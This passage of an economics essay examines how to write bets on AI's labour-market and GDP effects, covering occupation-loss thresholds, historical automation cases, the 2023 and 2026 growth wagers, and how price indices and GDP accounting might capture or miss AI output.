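The best-documented American case is the telephone operator. Around 1920, operating was one of the most common jobs for young women. Over the next two decades, AT&T installed mechanical switching in more than half of the US network. *Answering the Call of Automation* (James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, 2024) compares cities that switched at different times. Most operator jobs in a city disappeared once the machines arrived. Young women who entered the labour market afterwards were as likely to have work as before, because offices and restaurants hired more of them. But the existing operators were more likely to have lower-paid jobs or none a decade later.

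AT&T converted its telephone exchanges to automatic switching one city at a time, over decades. A bet that operator jobs would halve in a single city could have paid out within a year or two, but the national total did not halve in any three years of the interwar period. AI might not follow this pattern, because software spreads more easily than switching equipment. But companies still have to reorganise their work around it, and they won't all do so at once.

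Complete disappearance is rarer still. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016), James Bessen tracked the roughly 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census up to 2010. He attributed the disappearance of only one, elevator operators, mainly to automation. Others disappeared because people stopped wanting the service, as with boarding-house keepers, or because a technology became obsolete, as with telegraph operators. Bessen studied total elimination over sixty years, so his result is weak evidence of how often an occupation loses half its jobs.

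In *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market*, David Deming, Christopher Ong and Lawrence Summers (2025) added up how much each occupation's share of employment changed from decade to decade, going back to 1880. By this measure, the job mix changed less from 1990 to 2017 than in any other period on record, and much more in the middle of the 20th century. Change has picked up since. Retail sales fell from 7.5 percent of US jobs in 2013 to 5.7 percent in 2023, a drop of about a quarter. At a steady pace, that is about 8 percent every three years, far less than half.

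### Telling automation from other causes

Online shopping accounts for much of the decline in retail sales jobs, and whether that counts as automation is debatable. Call centres pose a similar problem. A reader of deBoer expected companies that had moved this work from Utah to India or Ireland to replace the foreign workers with chatbots as soon as that became cheaper. In that case, American employment would have fallen when the work moved abroad, before AI had any part in it, and the chatbots would eliminate jobs that no US survey covers.

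A job count alone can't separate these causes, but other figures can help.

| Cause | US jobs in the occupation | What else should change |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Fall | Customers get as much of the service as before, or more, usually at a lower price |
| Offshoring | Fall | Imports of the service and foreign employment rise |
| Falling demand | Fall | Customers buy less of the service |
| Reclassification | Fall on paper | The same workers reappear under another code |

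Translation would be a fairly clear case. If the number of translated pages kept rising while the number of translators fell and imports stayed flat, automation would be the obvious explanation. For most office work there is no count as simple as pages, so bettors would need a judge or would have to accept some ambiguity.

### AI-exposed jobs so far

The employer survey shows no collapse in the office occupations that people often expect AI to replace. It counted about 1.4 million accountants and auditors in both May 2022 and May 2025, and the number of marketing managers rose by a fifth. These figures are only weakly reassuring, since half the survey rounds behind the May 2025 figures took place before 2024. The survey also can't test Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs, because it doesn't record age and so can't show whether employers have stopped hiring beginners.

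*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used records from the payroll company ADP. It reported a 13 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed occupations, while employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. An August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", put employment among young workers in the most exposed jobs 19 percent below that of their peers.

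Critics of the original paper pointed instead to the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and to technology companies cutting back after a hiring boom during the pandemic. Both changes began before most companies had used ChatGPT for anything. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen had partly anticipated this objection. Their result held when they excluded technology firms and when they compared workers within the same company, which removes shocks that affect all of a company's staff equally. That comparison does not rule out the possibility that a company stopped training juniors to save money.

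Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and colleagues (2025) looked at the whole labour market in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*. The mix of US occupations had been changing slightly faster than it did when computers and the internet spread, but the change began before ChatGPT came out, and they saw no general disruption. This finding is compatible with a large fall in employment among people in their early twenties in a few occupations, because they make up a small part of the workforce and such a fall would hardly affect the overall mix.

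A 19 percent gap among the youngest workers means very little for deBoer's clause. If workers under 26 made up a tenth of an occupation, losing a fifth of them would reduce its total employment by 2 percent.

### A better clause

One of deBoer's readers suggested a minimum size of 1 million jobs. Manifold's *Of the top 18 jobs in the US in the year 2022* is stricter, covering only the 18 largest detailed occupations. Traders bet on which will be the first to lose half its workers. The market's creator worried about reclassification and promised to correct obvious cases. They also admitted that the count ignores changes in population, so a general fall in the number of workers could meet the condition.

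A clause for a bet made in early 2026 could deal with all of these problems:

The AI side wins if at least one detailed occupation in management, professional, sales or office work loses 30 percent or more of its share of total US employment between 2025 and 2028. Only occupations with at least 500,000 workers in 2025 count. The bet uses annual averages from the Current Population Survey. If the occupation codes change, the bettors compare the smallest set of codes that covers the same jobs in both years.

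The comparison group is all US workers, because the clause uses a share of total employment. Suppose a recession cut total employment by 10 percent and an occupation by 35 percent. The occupation's share would fall by

1 − 0.65/0.90 ≈ 28 percent,

and the condition would not be met.

The threshold is 30 percent, lower than deBoer's 50 percent, because a large occupation is much harder to halve. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, cognitive employment falls by 21.5 percent by 2030. Total employment also falls, so the cognitive share of it shrinks by roughly 14 percent. For one large occupation to reach 30 percent, its share would have to shrink about twice as much as the average, which seems likely in such an upheaval. To reach 50 percent, it would have to shrink between three and four times as much.

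Testing the clause on the housing crash led to the restriction to office and professional work. US construction employment fell by about 28 percent between 2007 and 2010, and some building trades lost more. Without the restriction, job losses among carpenters could have come close to triggering the clause, even though AI didn't cause them. The table applies both versions to this and other past cases, reading deBoer's wording literally.

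| Past case | DeBoer's clause | Improved clause |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators, 2022–2025 | False alarm | No alarm: too few workers |
| The 21 occupations merged in 2017 | False alarm | No alarm: the codes cover the same jobs |
| Building trades, 2007–2010 | No alarm: less than half | No alarm: not office or professional work |
| Retail sales, 2013–2023 | No alarm: too gradual | No alarm: too gradual |
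| Telephone operators, 1920–1940 | Missed signal: too gradual nationally | Missed signal: too gradual nationally |

The improved clause avoids the false alarms but, like the original, misses the replacement of telephone operators, one of the largest automation projects in American history. That is acceptable in a bet on whether AI will be faster than earlier technologies, but not in one on whether AI will eventually eliminate an occupation.

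Some risk of a false alarm remains. If 50 occupations were large enough to qualify and each had a 0.1 percent chance of shrinking that much for ordinary reasons, the total risk would be about 5 percent. Offshoring, or a credit crisis that shut down mortgage lending, could hit one kind of office work much harder than the rest. To reduce the risk further, the two sides could name five or ten occupations in advance and require at least two of them to shrink that much. The AI side would then have to predict which jobs are most vulnerable, and couldn't win because of an occupation that neither side had thought about.

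## How fast output must grow to count as evidence

GDP covers a whole economy, so losing a few hundred jobs in a small occupation cannot settle a bet on output. The bettors still have to decide how much growth is enough. Matthew Barnett's two growth bets from 2023 require world output to rise by more than 30 percent in a year. The largest bet so far, from August 2026, requires US output per head to rise by 15 percent.

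### The 2023 bets on world output

Barnett made his first growth bet with Ted Sanders, who saw very little chance that AGI would greatly speed up growth by 2043. Under the terms, which Caplan reproduces, Barnett wins if, by 1 January 2043, either real gross world product or world primary energy consumption in any single year exceeds 130 percent of its previous yearly peak. (Primary energy is the energy in sources such as coal, oil and sunlight before it is turned into electricity or petrol.) Barnett staked $1,000 and Sanders $4,000, both tied to the value of a stock market fund, so Barnett's break-even probability is 20 percent.

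Caplan then took the same side as Sanders for half as much money, $2,000 against Barnett's $500. His version leaves out energy, so Barnett has one way to win instead of two. Since the odds are the same, Caplan got a better deal than Sanders.

The difference is probably small. World energy use has recently grown by only 1 or 2 percent a year, and a 30 percent rise would mean adding slightly more than China's entire consumption in one year. That is unlikely without a huge increase in output too. The energy clause matters mainly if output soars but the official figures don't show it, because energy is measured in physical units that need no correction for inflation.

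Caplan could be right that world output can't double in a year and still lose this bet, because at 30 percent annual growth, output takes more than two and a half years to double.

The terms of Barnett's bet with Caplan also don't specify a data source. He lists acceptable sources in *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*, a question on the prediction site Manifold that he describes as the subject of the bet. It accepts figures from the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the United Nations or another highly credible institution, and Barnett reserves the right to exclude figures he finds unreliable. If the highest annual world output through 2025 were $100 trillion, for example, output in 2026 would have to exceed $130 trillion to meet the 30% threshold.

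Those amounts have to be in constant prices. World output in current dollars rose by about 14 percent in 2021, more than twice its real growth, because prices and exchange rates also moved. The choice of institution also matters, though less. For its headline figure for world growth, the World Bank weights countries by their output at market exchange rates. The IMF adjusts for what money buys in each country, which gives more weight to fast-growing poorer countries and usually produces a slightly higher number. If any one institution's figure is enough, Barnett can use the highest.

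### The bet of August 2026

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* has much more detailed terms. In a post on the social network X on 14 August 2026, Ben Moll proposed a bet, and the parties agreed on the terms over the next two days. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, staked $10,000 on fast growth, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. Moll and Andrew Ho bet against them, staking $40,000 and $200,000 respectively. The totals are $60,000 and $240,000, so the odds and break-even probability are again 4 to 1 and 20 percent.

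These are three separate bets, both legally and in practice. MacAskill is betting against Moll, and Albanie and Cohen are each betting against Ho. Ho therefore carries five sixths of the risk on his and Moll's side, although Moll proposed the bet and is better known.

More people may have joined the bet since. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), which summarises a post by Arnold Kling, reports that Moll would pay $80,000 if he loses and receive $20,000 if he wins. It lists the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on MacAskill's side and the economist Robin Hanson on Moll's, though neither is named in the August terms. Patel may have matched MacAskill's $10,000, which would have doubled Moll's stakes to these amounts, but this is a guess.

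Alex Tabarrok, the economist who would hear appeals in Caplan's midterm bet, welcomed the wager in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). He is known for calling a bet "a tax on bullshit", but he thought both sides were sincere and disagreed, and he would side with Moll.

The fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per head in any quarter, up to the last quarter of 2033, is at least 15 percent above its previous peak. The previous peak is the highest level in any quarter that is at least a year old. If *y*(*Q*) is real GDP per head in quarter *Q*, the condition is

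*y*(*Q*) ≥ 1.15 × max *y*(*t*), for all quarters *t* up to *Q* − 4.

When an economy grows without interruption, its previous peak is its level four quarters earlier, so the condition amounts to 15 percent growth over four quarters, or about 3.6 percent a quarter. After a recession, the previous peak may be higher than that level, in which case the economy has to grow by more than 15 percent to meet the condition.

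### What the peak rule excludes

The pandemic shows why the bettors wanted this rule. US real GDP fell by about 9 percent between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, then rose by about 12 percent over the next year. Someone who had bet on 10 percent growth over four quarters would have won because businesses reopened. Measured from the peak at the end of 2019, however, output had grown by less than 2 percent, and output per person by even less.

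The American rebound would not have reached 15 percent even without the peak rule. Other rebounds would. Britain's output in the second quarter of 2021 was more than 20 percent higher than a year earlier and was still below its level at the end of 2019. In general, if output falls by a fraction *f* and then returns to where it started, it grows by

1/(1 − *f*) − 1.

This reaches 15 percent when *f* is about 13 percent. Without the peak rule, Moll and Ho could have lost $240,000 because of a deep slump followed by a full recovery, even if AI had contributed nothing to the recovery.

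The rule puts the fast-growth side at only a slight disadvantage. Suppose output per head falls by 5 percent, from 100 to 95, and AI then makes it grow by 18 percent a year. After four quarters it reaches 112, only 12 percent above the old peak. One quarter later, it is nearly 17 percent above the peak and the fast-growth side wins the bet. A recession would change the result only if it came just before the deadline or if the boom ended quickly.

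Barnett's bets with Sanders and Caplan also measure growth from the previous peak, although this makes less difference with annual figures for the whole world. World output fell by about 3 percent in 2020 and grew by more than 6 percent in 2021, which left it about 3 percent above its 2019 level.

### Who counts, and which figures settle it

The terms also count only humans when measuring GDP per head. MacAskill's side wanted this in case statisticians ever included AI systems in the population, because output per head could then stagnate during an enormous boom. For example, if a country of 340 million people tripled its output while adding 680 million AI systems to its population, its output per head would not grow. The US government seems very unlikely to change its definition of population by 2033, but Moll gives up nothing by accepting the clause if he expects the same.

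Data revisions are a more realistic problem. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis normally publishes three estimates of GDP for each quarter, roughly one, two and three months after the quarter ends, and keeps revising the figures in later years. If a release shows that GDP has grown between 14.5 and 15.5 percent from its peak, the bettors wait for the third estimate for that quarter. Otherwise, they settle on the published figure, and later revisions do not reopen a settled bet.

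The band looks wide enough for ordinary revisions between the first and third estimates, which typically change the level of GDP by a small fraction of a percent. It works less well for the large revisions that come later. Suppose the third estimate for a quarter in 2031 shows 14.8 percent and a revision a year later raises it to 15.7 percent. The bet settles as soon as "any" release shows a qualifying quarter, which suggests the fast-growth side wins, but the close-call rule suggests the third estimate was final. The parties would probably need the neutral arbiter whom the terms mention but do not name.

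The bet's terms might also need to allow for another government shutdown. Because of the shutdown in the autumn of 2025, the bureau published only two estimates for the third quarter of that year. If growth in such a quarter were close to the threshold, the bettors would have no third estimate to settle the bet.

The fast-growth side wins as soon as the figures for one quarter meet the condition, even if growth collapses immediately afterwards. If the second quarter of 2030 qualifies, for example, the bet settles that year. Moll and Ho win only if no quarter qualifies, so they have to wait until early 2034, when the bureau first publishes figures for the end of 2033.

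| | Barnett–Sanders, 2023 | Barnett–Caplan, 2023 | MacAskill and others–Moll and Ho, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Real gross world product or world energy use | Real gross world product | US real GDP per head |
| Required rise | More than 30% | More than 30% | At least 15% |
| Starting point | Previous yearly peak | Previous yearly peak | Highest quarter at least a year earlier |
| Deadline | 1 January 2043 | 1 January 2043 | Last quarter of 2033 |
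| Stake on fast growth | $1,000 | $500 | $60,000 |
| Stake against it | $4,000 | $2,000 | $240,000 |

### How fast 10, 15 and 30 percent are

Growth rates are easier to judge as doubling times. An economy that grows at a rate *g* doubles in

ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

years. The table also shows how much larger it would be after seven years, roughly the time between the August 2026 bet and its deadline.

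| Growth a year | Doubling time | Size after seven years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.15 times |
| 5% | 14.2 years | 1.4 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 1.9 times |
| 15% | 5.0 years | 2.7 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 6.3 times |

An economy growing at 2 percent a year, the long-run American average per head, takes seven years to grow by 15 percent. MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen need 15 percent growth in a single year to win. That growth does not have to last, so they could win with an economy much smaller than 2.7 times its present size.

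If world output grew by 30 percent in a year, the increase alone would be more than the United States now produces annually. World output has not grown by as much as 7 percent in any year since 1961, when the World Bank's growth figures begin.

Individual countries have grown much faster, some while at war and others while catching up with richer countries by adopting existing technology. The last column multiplies each record by 1.5, for reasons explained below.

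| Economy and period | Fastest calendar year | Growth of total real output | 1.5 times the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| World since 1961 | 1964 | About 6.6% | 10% |
| United States since 1930 | 1942 | 18.9% | 28% |
| United States since 1950 | 1950 | 8.7% | 13% |
| Japan since 1956 | 1960 | About 13% | 20% |
| South Korea since 1961 | 1973 | About 15% | 22% |
| China since 1978 | 1984 | About 15% | 23% |

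All three Asian economies had growing populations, so none of them reached 15 percent per head in its record year. Steady catch-up growth is slower. According to Marginal Revolution, India's GDP per head grew by about 4.8 percent a year between 2011 and 2023, or 77 percent in total. The August bet is therefore on whether the United States, which has no country far ahead of it to copy, will grow faster than these countries did in their best years.

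In a very small country, one discovery can cause growth that would be astonishing for the world as a whole. Guyana has fewer than a million people, and its economy grew by more than 60 percent in 2022 because oil companies had begun pumping from large offshore fields. So whether some country grows by 30 percent would be a useless test of AI.

The American record poses the biggest problem for Moll and Ho. Total output grew by more than 15 percent in each year from 1941 to 1943, and output per head did so in 1941 and 1942. Defence spending rose from a few percent of GDP to around 40 percent as the government bought weapons. People who had been unemployed during the Depression went to work in factories, and many women took paid jobs for the first time. The peak rule would not have excluded this growth, because output had already passed its 1929 level. A mobilisation on that scale before 2034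 could produce a false alarm, though a modern economy with 4 percent unemployment has far fewer idle workers to draw on.

### The 1.5-times rule

One of deBoer's readers sets the threshold at 1.5 times the fastest growth on record. He says he made a bet of this kind with the team behind the AI 2027 scenario, on the average growth of US real GDP over any five consecutive years. He put the record at about 13.3 percent a year, for the period ending in 1943, and set the threshold at 20 percent. (Official yearly growth rates give an average closer to 14 percent for those years, which would put the threshold at 21 percent.) He also offered a single-year version with a threshold of 28 percent, based on the 18.9 percent growth of 1942. Both would settle in 2030.

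It isn't clear that the team ever confirmed this bet. In a post on reactions to its scenario *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project reported that it was still working through many offers and had officially confirmed two bets, neither about GDP. The software entrepreneur Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI would not reach the scenario's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit bet $800 against the team's $100 that the scenario would prove less accurate by April 2028 than an earlier forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its main authors. At those odds the team needs only an 11 percent chance of winning to break even. The post still called the odds "criminal" and suggested that the team was basically giving money to Kulveit.

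The reader's rule has the advantage of adjusting the threshold to what people are betting on, so a bet on world output gets a lower threshold than a bet on one country. It also makes a false alarm unlikely, because growth would have to beat the record by half for reasons other than AI.

But the threshold depends heavily on which years count. It is 28 percent if the American record includes the Second World War, but 13 percent, a little below the line in the August bet, if the record starts in 1950. An economy could grow faster than any large peacetime economy ever has, for several years, without approaching 28 percent. The wartime threshold is therefore suitable for testing the most extreme forecasts, such as output doubling every year, but much less suitable for testing whether AI has changed the economy at all.

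The rule gives about 10 percent for the world. By that standard, the 30 percent threshold in Barnett's bets looks extremely high, at four and a half times the record. It fits his claim, though, because he was betting on explosive growth in Davidson's sense. But Caplan would still win if world output grew by 20 percent a year for a decade, becoming six times as large.

### World or country, total or per head

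Changing the region can matter more than changing the percentage. Suppose US output grows by 15 percent in a year while the rest of the world grows by 3 percent. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output at market exchange rates, so world output grows by

0.25 × 15 + 0.75 × 3 = 6 percent.

This is below the 1964 record. An American boom large enough to settle the August bet could leave world growth within its historical range. If the United States grew by 30 percent, world growth would still be under 10 percent.

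World output is a good measure for people who think AI will transform production everywhere. It also keeps sceptics from losing because of oil, tax rules or companies relocating, since one country's gain is often another's loss. But it makes the bet partly about how fast the technology spreads to poorer countries. Barnett and Caplan disagree about that too, so their bet tests several beliefs at once. Caplan's bet with Karnofsky also uses gross world product, so it too depends partly on how fast the technology spreads.

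The choice between total output and output per head makes little difference over a single year. If the population grows by half a percent, 15 percent growth in output per head requires total growth of about 15.6 percent. The choice matters more over longer periods and at lower thresholds. US output grew by almost 6 percent a year on average from 1962 to 1966, but population growth accounted for more than one percentage point of that.

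### One year or several

Growth over a year can also be measured in different ways. Calendar-year growth compares two yearly averages, which smooths out sudden changes. The August bet compares single quarters, which makes the test easier to pass when growth is speeding up.

The US recovery of 1950 could count as growth of about 13 percent or about 8 percent, depending on how a bet's clause measures it. Output grew by 8.7 percent in that calendar year. In the last quarter, it was about 13 percent above its level a year earlier, as the country came out of a mild recession and began fighting in Korea. Measured from the peak before the recession, output had risen by about 12 percent over two years. The population had grown by about 3.5 percent in that time, so output per head had risen by only about 8 percent.

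In Anthropic's extreme scenario, a bet on 15 percent growth in the calendar year 2029 would probably fail, but under the rules of the August bet, the fast-growth side would probably win in early 2030 unless growth slowed immediately. Moll and Imas describe the bet as a claim that growth will stay below 15 percent "in every year through 2033". A reader who took this to mean calendar years would slightly underestimate the chance that the fast-growth side wins.

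If US GDP reached Jack Clark's figure of $44 trillion by 2030, the outcome of Moll's bet would depend on when the growth came. He would win if it were spread evenly, because growth would stay below 10 percent a year, but he would lose if most of it came in the last year, as in the scenario.

Averaging growth over several years makes a test harder to pass. If growth speeds up from 5 to 10, 20, 30 and then 40 percent, the average over the five years is about 20 percent. Growth would exceed the one-year limit of deBoer's reader, 28 percent, in the fourth year, but would not exceed his five-year limit until the fifth. His 2030 deadline makes the five-year test especially demanding. If US growth in 2026 is about 2.5 percent, the following four years would have to average about 25 percent to bring the five-year average up to 20.

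Averaging growth over more than one year protects against a single freak year, but much less against a long war, since American growth was high for five years in a row around 1942. The main reason to use an average is that the bettors care about sustained growth. People who expect AI to keep raising growth should be willing to wait for a second fast year, and a bet that ends after one good quarter can't show whether they were right.

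### Current growth and what forecasters expect

US growth is far below any of these thresholds. Moll and Imas put the present rate at about 2 percent a year. *AI's phony war?*, a newsletter post from April 2026, reports that the Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve projected annual growth of slightly less than 2 percent for the next decade and that Goldman Sachs expected just over 2 percent. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI might add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

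Even the more optimistic economists forecast growth well below 10 percent. EconoTimes reports that Gad Levanon expects the US economy to grow 3 to 4 percent a year through 2031 if it avoids a recession, partly because he expects a second investment boom, in products built on AI. EconoTimes also cites an estimate that AI-related investment contributed 1.39 percentage points to US growth in the four quarters to September 2026. This is a large share of a 2 percent growth rate, but it comes from building data centres and doesn't yet show that AI makes the rest of the economy more productive. Part of it would disappear if companies merely stopped increasing their investment.

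Forecasting sites have given explosive growth much better chances. In July 2025, traders in Barnett's Manifold market priced a year of more than 30 percent world growth at 45 percent before 2043 and 36 percent before 2040. If 45 percent were right, Barnett could expect to gain

0.45 × 2,000 − 0.55 × 500 = $625

from Caplan, before any change in the value of the shares. But these are play-money prices on a question that may stay open for 17 more years, which gives traders little reason to correct a mistake. One commenter hoped the answer would be no because such growth "would be the end of humankind". People who believe that have even less reason to care about a payout in 2043.

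Barnett's Metaculus question, *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow*, asks whether world output would rise by at least 30 percent in any of the 15 years after AI reached human level. In late 2025, the 165 forecasters gave this a 57 percent chance. The question separates the arrival of powerful AI from its effects, which is useful because Moll and Imas already accept that AI's capabilities are exploding and dispute only the economic consequences. A real bet could have the same form, with all stakes returned if human-level AI didn't arrive.

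The AI Futures Project complained that most offers to bet came down to whether there would be an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028, and asked instead for bets on what would happen if there were one. A growth bet that applies only if AI first reaches some level would give the two sides information they can't get from arguing about dates. But they would have to agree on what counts as human-level AI, which is what most growth bettors are trying to avoid.

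The other answers on Metaculus aren't very consistent. The median date for world output first exceeding 130 percent of its earlier peak was March 2051, yet forecasters gave only a 34 percent chance that output would double within any four years before 2050. Doubling in four years takes average growth of 18.9 percent a year. If one of those years reached 30 percent, the other three would need to average only 15.4 percent, so a year of 30 percent growth should usually come with a four-year doubling unless the boom were extremely short. Another median put a 25 percent rise 3.4 years after AGI, which is hard to reconcile with only a 57 percent chance of 30 percent growth within 15 years of human-level AI. Different people answered the questions, and some used different definitions, so these numbers are only a rough guide to how seriously forecasters take explosive growth.

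Individual forecasts vary even more. *Addressing Objections to the Intelligence Explosion*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts about 60 percent odds on the kind of growth that AI 2027 describes. A reader asked what chance of more than 10 percent GDP growth in 2029 this implied, and offered to bet. The question was sensible because that kind of growth could begin in 2029 or 2035, and the forecast doesn't specify when.

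### A lower threshold

The 15 percent threshold makes Moll's bet safer than his published view. He and Imas argue that growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. His $40,000 stake supports that claim less than readers might assume, because he keeps the money if growth reaches 12 percent in 2031 or 20 percent in 2036. Output per head could grow by 10 percent a year until the deadline and almost double, and MacAskill would still owe him $10,000. Anyone who used that result to judge whether AI had transformed the economy would be seriously misled.

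A threshold of 5 percent would catch such a change, but growth could also pass it without transformative AI. Ege Erdil and Barnett used it as a milestone in Epoch AI's podcast *Disagreements on AGI timelines*. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Barnett's median date for growth above 5 percent was between 2035 and 2040, while Erdil's was between 2055 and 2060. Those dates are about 20 years apart, far enough for the two to bet against each other. It would be a poor bet for Moll, who considers 4 to 5 percent a reasonable baseline and could lose while being right about nearly everything. Growth in the United States also exceeded 5 percent for years at a time in the 1960s.

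For US output per head, 10 percent seems a better threshold than either, as long as the bettors keep the peak rule. Growth over four quarters reached about 13 percent in 1950 and about 12 percent in 2021, and both would have been false alarms without the rule. The rule lowers those figures to about 8 percent and less than 2 percent, and nothing else in the official quarterly series, which begins in 1947, reaches 10 percent. The threshold is also twice the top of Moll's baseline and below what Amodei, Aschenbrenner and Douglas have described, so a result on either side of it would be unexpected under one of these views.

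A 10 percent line with a peak rule would filter out every precedent except war. To exclude war too, the bettors could ignore any year in which defence spending rose by more than, say, 3 percent of GDP. They would also have to adjust the odds, since 10 percent growth is more likely than 15, and MacAskill's side could hardly expect 4 to 1 for it. The same reasoning supports a line of about 10 percent for a bet on the whole world, because the record for world growth is 6.6 percent and a rebound like that of 2021 would not reach the line. Testing explosive growth as Davidson defined it still requires a 30 percent line, but a bet at that level would not detect world growth of three times the record rate.

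## Whether official output figures would show a transformation

A 10 percent threshold works only if the official figures record the growth. In 1987, after companies had been buying computers for years, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Messer (2026), whose company sells AI software, recalls in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* that US productivity growth picked up only after another decade of investment. Messer sees the same paradox with AI today. Delay explains part of it, but the way statisticians calculate output may also contribute.

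### How statisticians calculate real GDP

GDP is the total spending on final goods and services: consumption, investment, government purchases, and exports minus imports. To get real GDP, statisticians divide the spending in each category by a price index. If spending on haircuts rises by 6 percent and the price of a haircut rises by 4 percent, people are getting about 2 percent more haircuts.

This is harder when the product itself changes. Conversable Economist (2026) gives the example of computers, whose US consumer price index fell by three quarters between 2005 and 2018. This means that a machine with the features of a 2005 computer would have cost three quarters less in 2018, not that people paid three quarters less for the computers they bought. By this measure, someone who spent the same amount in both years got four times as much computer in 2018.

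Statisticians then weight each category by its share of spending, so a huge increase in something that people spend little on barely affects the total. If *s*₀ and *s*₁ are a product's share of spending before and after a change, and its quantity goes from *q*₀ to *q*₁, its contribution to total output *Y* is roughly

Δ ln *Y* ≈ ½(*s*₀ + *s*₁) × ln(*q*₁/*q*₀),

the average spending share times the change in the logarithm of the quantity.

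Suppose an AI service takes 5 percent of all spending and its price falls by 99 percent, while the rest of the economy stays the same. If people use a hundred times as much of it, its share of spending stays at 5 percent. Its contribution is 0.05 × ln 100 ≈ 0.23, so measured output rises by about 26 percent. If they use only twenty times as much, they spend a fifth as much on it as before, and its share falls to about 1 percent. The average of the old and new shares is about 3 percent, so the contribution is 0.03 × ln 20 ≈ 0.09, and measured output rises by about 9 percent.

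Over ten years, those gains would add about 2.3 and 0.9 percent a year. An enormous technical improvement could therefore leave growth far below every bet's threshold.

The formula uses the average share because either share alone can be very misleading. Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, illustrates this in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (2026) with an invention that turns lead into gold. People spend almost nothing on gold before the invention, so the old share makes a 99 percent price cut look worthless. Afterwards they might spend 1 percent of their income on things made of gold. That much gold would have cost them a full year's income at the old price, so the new share makes the invention look as if it had doubled their income.

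The US Bureau of Economic Analysis uses a slightly different method, the chained Fisher index. It calculates growth once at old prices and once at new prices, takes the geometric mean, and links the results for successive periods. This would give nearly the same answer as the formula if the price of the AI service fell steadily over ten years, but a very different answer if the whole fall happened between one period and the next.

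| Growth in total output | Use rises a hundredfold | Use rises twentyfold |
|---|---|---|
| At old prices | 495% | 95% |
| At new prices | 5% | 1% |
| Average-share formula | 26% | 9% |
| Fisher index in a single step | 150% | 40% |

AI prices may be falling fast enough for this to matter. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) tracked the price of the cheapest model at each level of performance on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The price per token (a fragment of a word) fell about 97 percent a year. Because models also gave longer answers, the price of a given piece of work fell more slowly, at about 94 percent a year. At that pace, a 99 percent fall takes about 20 months.

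Statistical agencies are much more cautious and rarely record quality-adjusted price falls of more than 20 to 30 percent a year, even in fast-moving technology sectors. How they adjust AI prices for quality could decide the August 2026 bet, in which Moll and Ho stand to lose $240,000. Suppose AI services sold to final users made up a steady 5 percent of GDP. If statisticians accepted a 94 percent price fall, those services would add about 15 percent to real GDP in a year, and with a little ordinary growth the fast-growth side would win. If they recorded a 30 percent fall, the services would add 1.8 percent.

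The larger figure may be too high. Korinek and McKelvey measure quality by benchmark scores, and they acknowledge that economic value may not rise as much as the scores do.

### Work that GDP doesn't count

Cunningham gives two reasons why GDP could understate AI's effects. AI reduces people's need to buy things from each other, and statisticians infer the output of many services from the wages of the people who provide them.

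Suppose a couple use a chatbot to write their wills instead of paying a lawyer $1,000. They still get their wills, but GDP falls by $1,000. GDP recovers if they spend the money on something else and the lawyer finds other work, and the couple are then better off by whatever they bought. But if the lawyer can't find other work, or the couple prefer to work less, GDP stays lower.

*AI Dark Output*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a similar example for businesses. A company stops buying a $10,000 human resources service and does the work itself with $10 of AI tokens, and SemiAnalysis concludes that GDP falls by $9,990. This seems wrong for an ordinary company, because GDP counts only final sales, to avoid counting the same work twice. If the company sells $1 million worth of furniture to households, GDP includes that $1 million whether human resources cost $10,000 or $10. The company's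 extra profit offsets its supplier's lost income, so GDP doesn't fall, and it rises if the supplier's staff find other work.

The same rule explains why much of AI's output is hard to see in GDP. Fortune (2025) reports that Goldman Sachs economists compared AI to a semiconductor, which enters GDP only when someone buys the laptop that contains it. But if AI helps a company make more laptops, the extra laptops count toward GDP.

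Free services are a clearer gap in the official figures. Coyle and Poquiz (2025) report in *Making AI Count* that OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service in May 2025 and an estimated 400 million weekly users. Roughly 96 percent of users were therefore on the free version, and whatever they gained from it did not appear in household consumption figures.

Cunningham's second reason applies most clearly to government. Policing and most schooling aren't sold at market prices, so statisticians often value them at what they cost to provide. Suppose a tax office with 100 employees starts using AI and processes the same returns with 50. If its output is measured by its costs, the accounts will show a large fall in output despite the large gain in productivity. Coyle and Poquiz expect this to cause significant underestimates of AI's value in public services, although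 some statisticians already try to measure results in health and education directly.

Private services can have the same problem. If statisticians measure consulting output by dividing spending by an index of consultants' wages, the result is little more than hours worked. A consultant who does twice as much in an hour appears no more productive.

If official figures miss productivity gains in part of the economy, they could hide some growth, but probably not a boom. Suppose a sixth of the economy, about the size of US government purchases, could never show productivity gains. The rest would have to grow by 18 percent instead of 15 for measured total growth to reach 15 percent. An economy already growing by 15 percent would probably reach 18 percent soon afterwards.

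### How much growth could stay hidden

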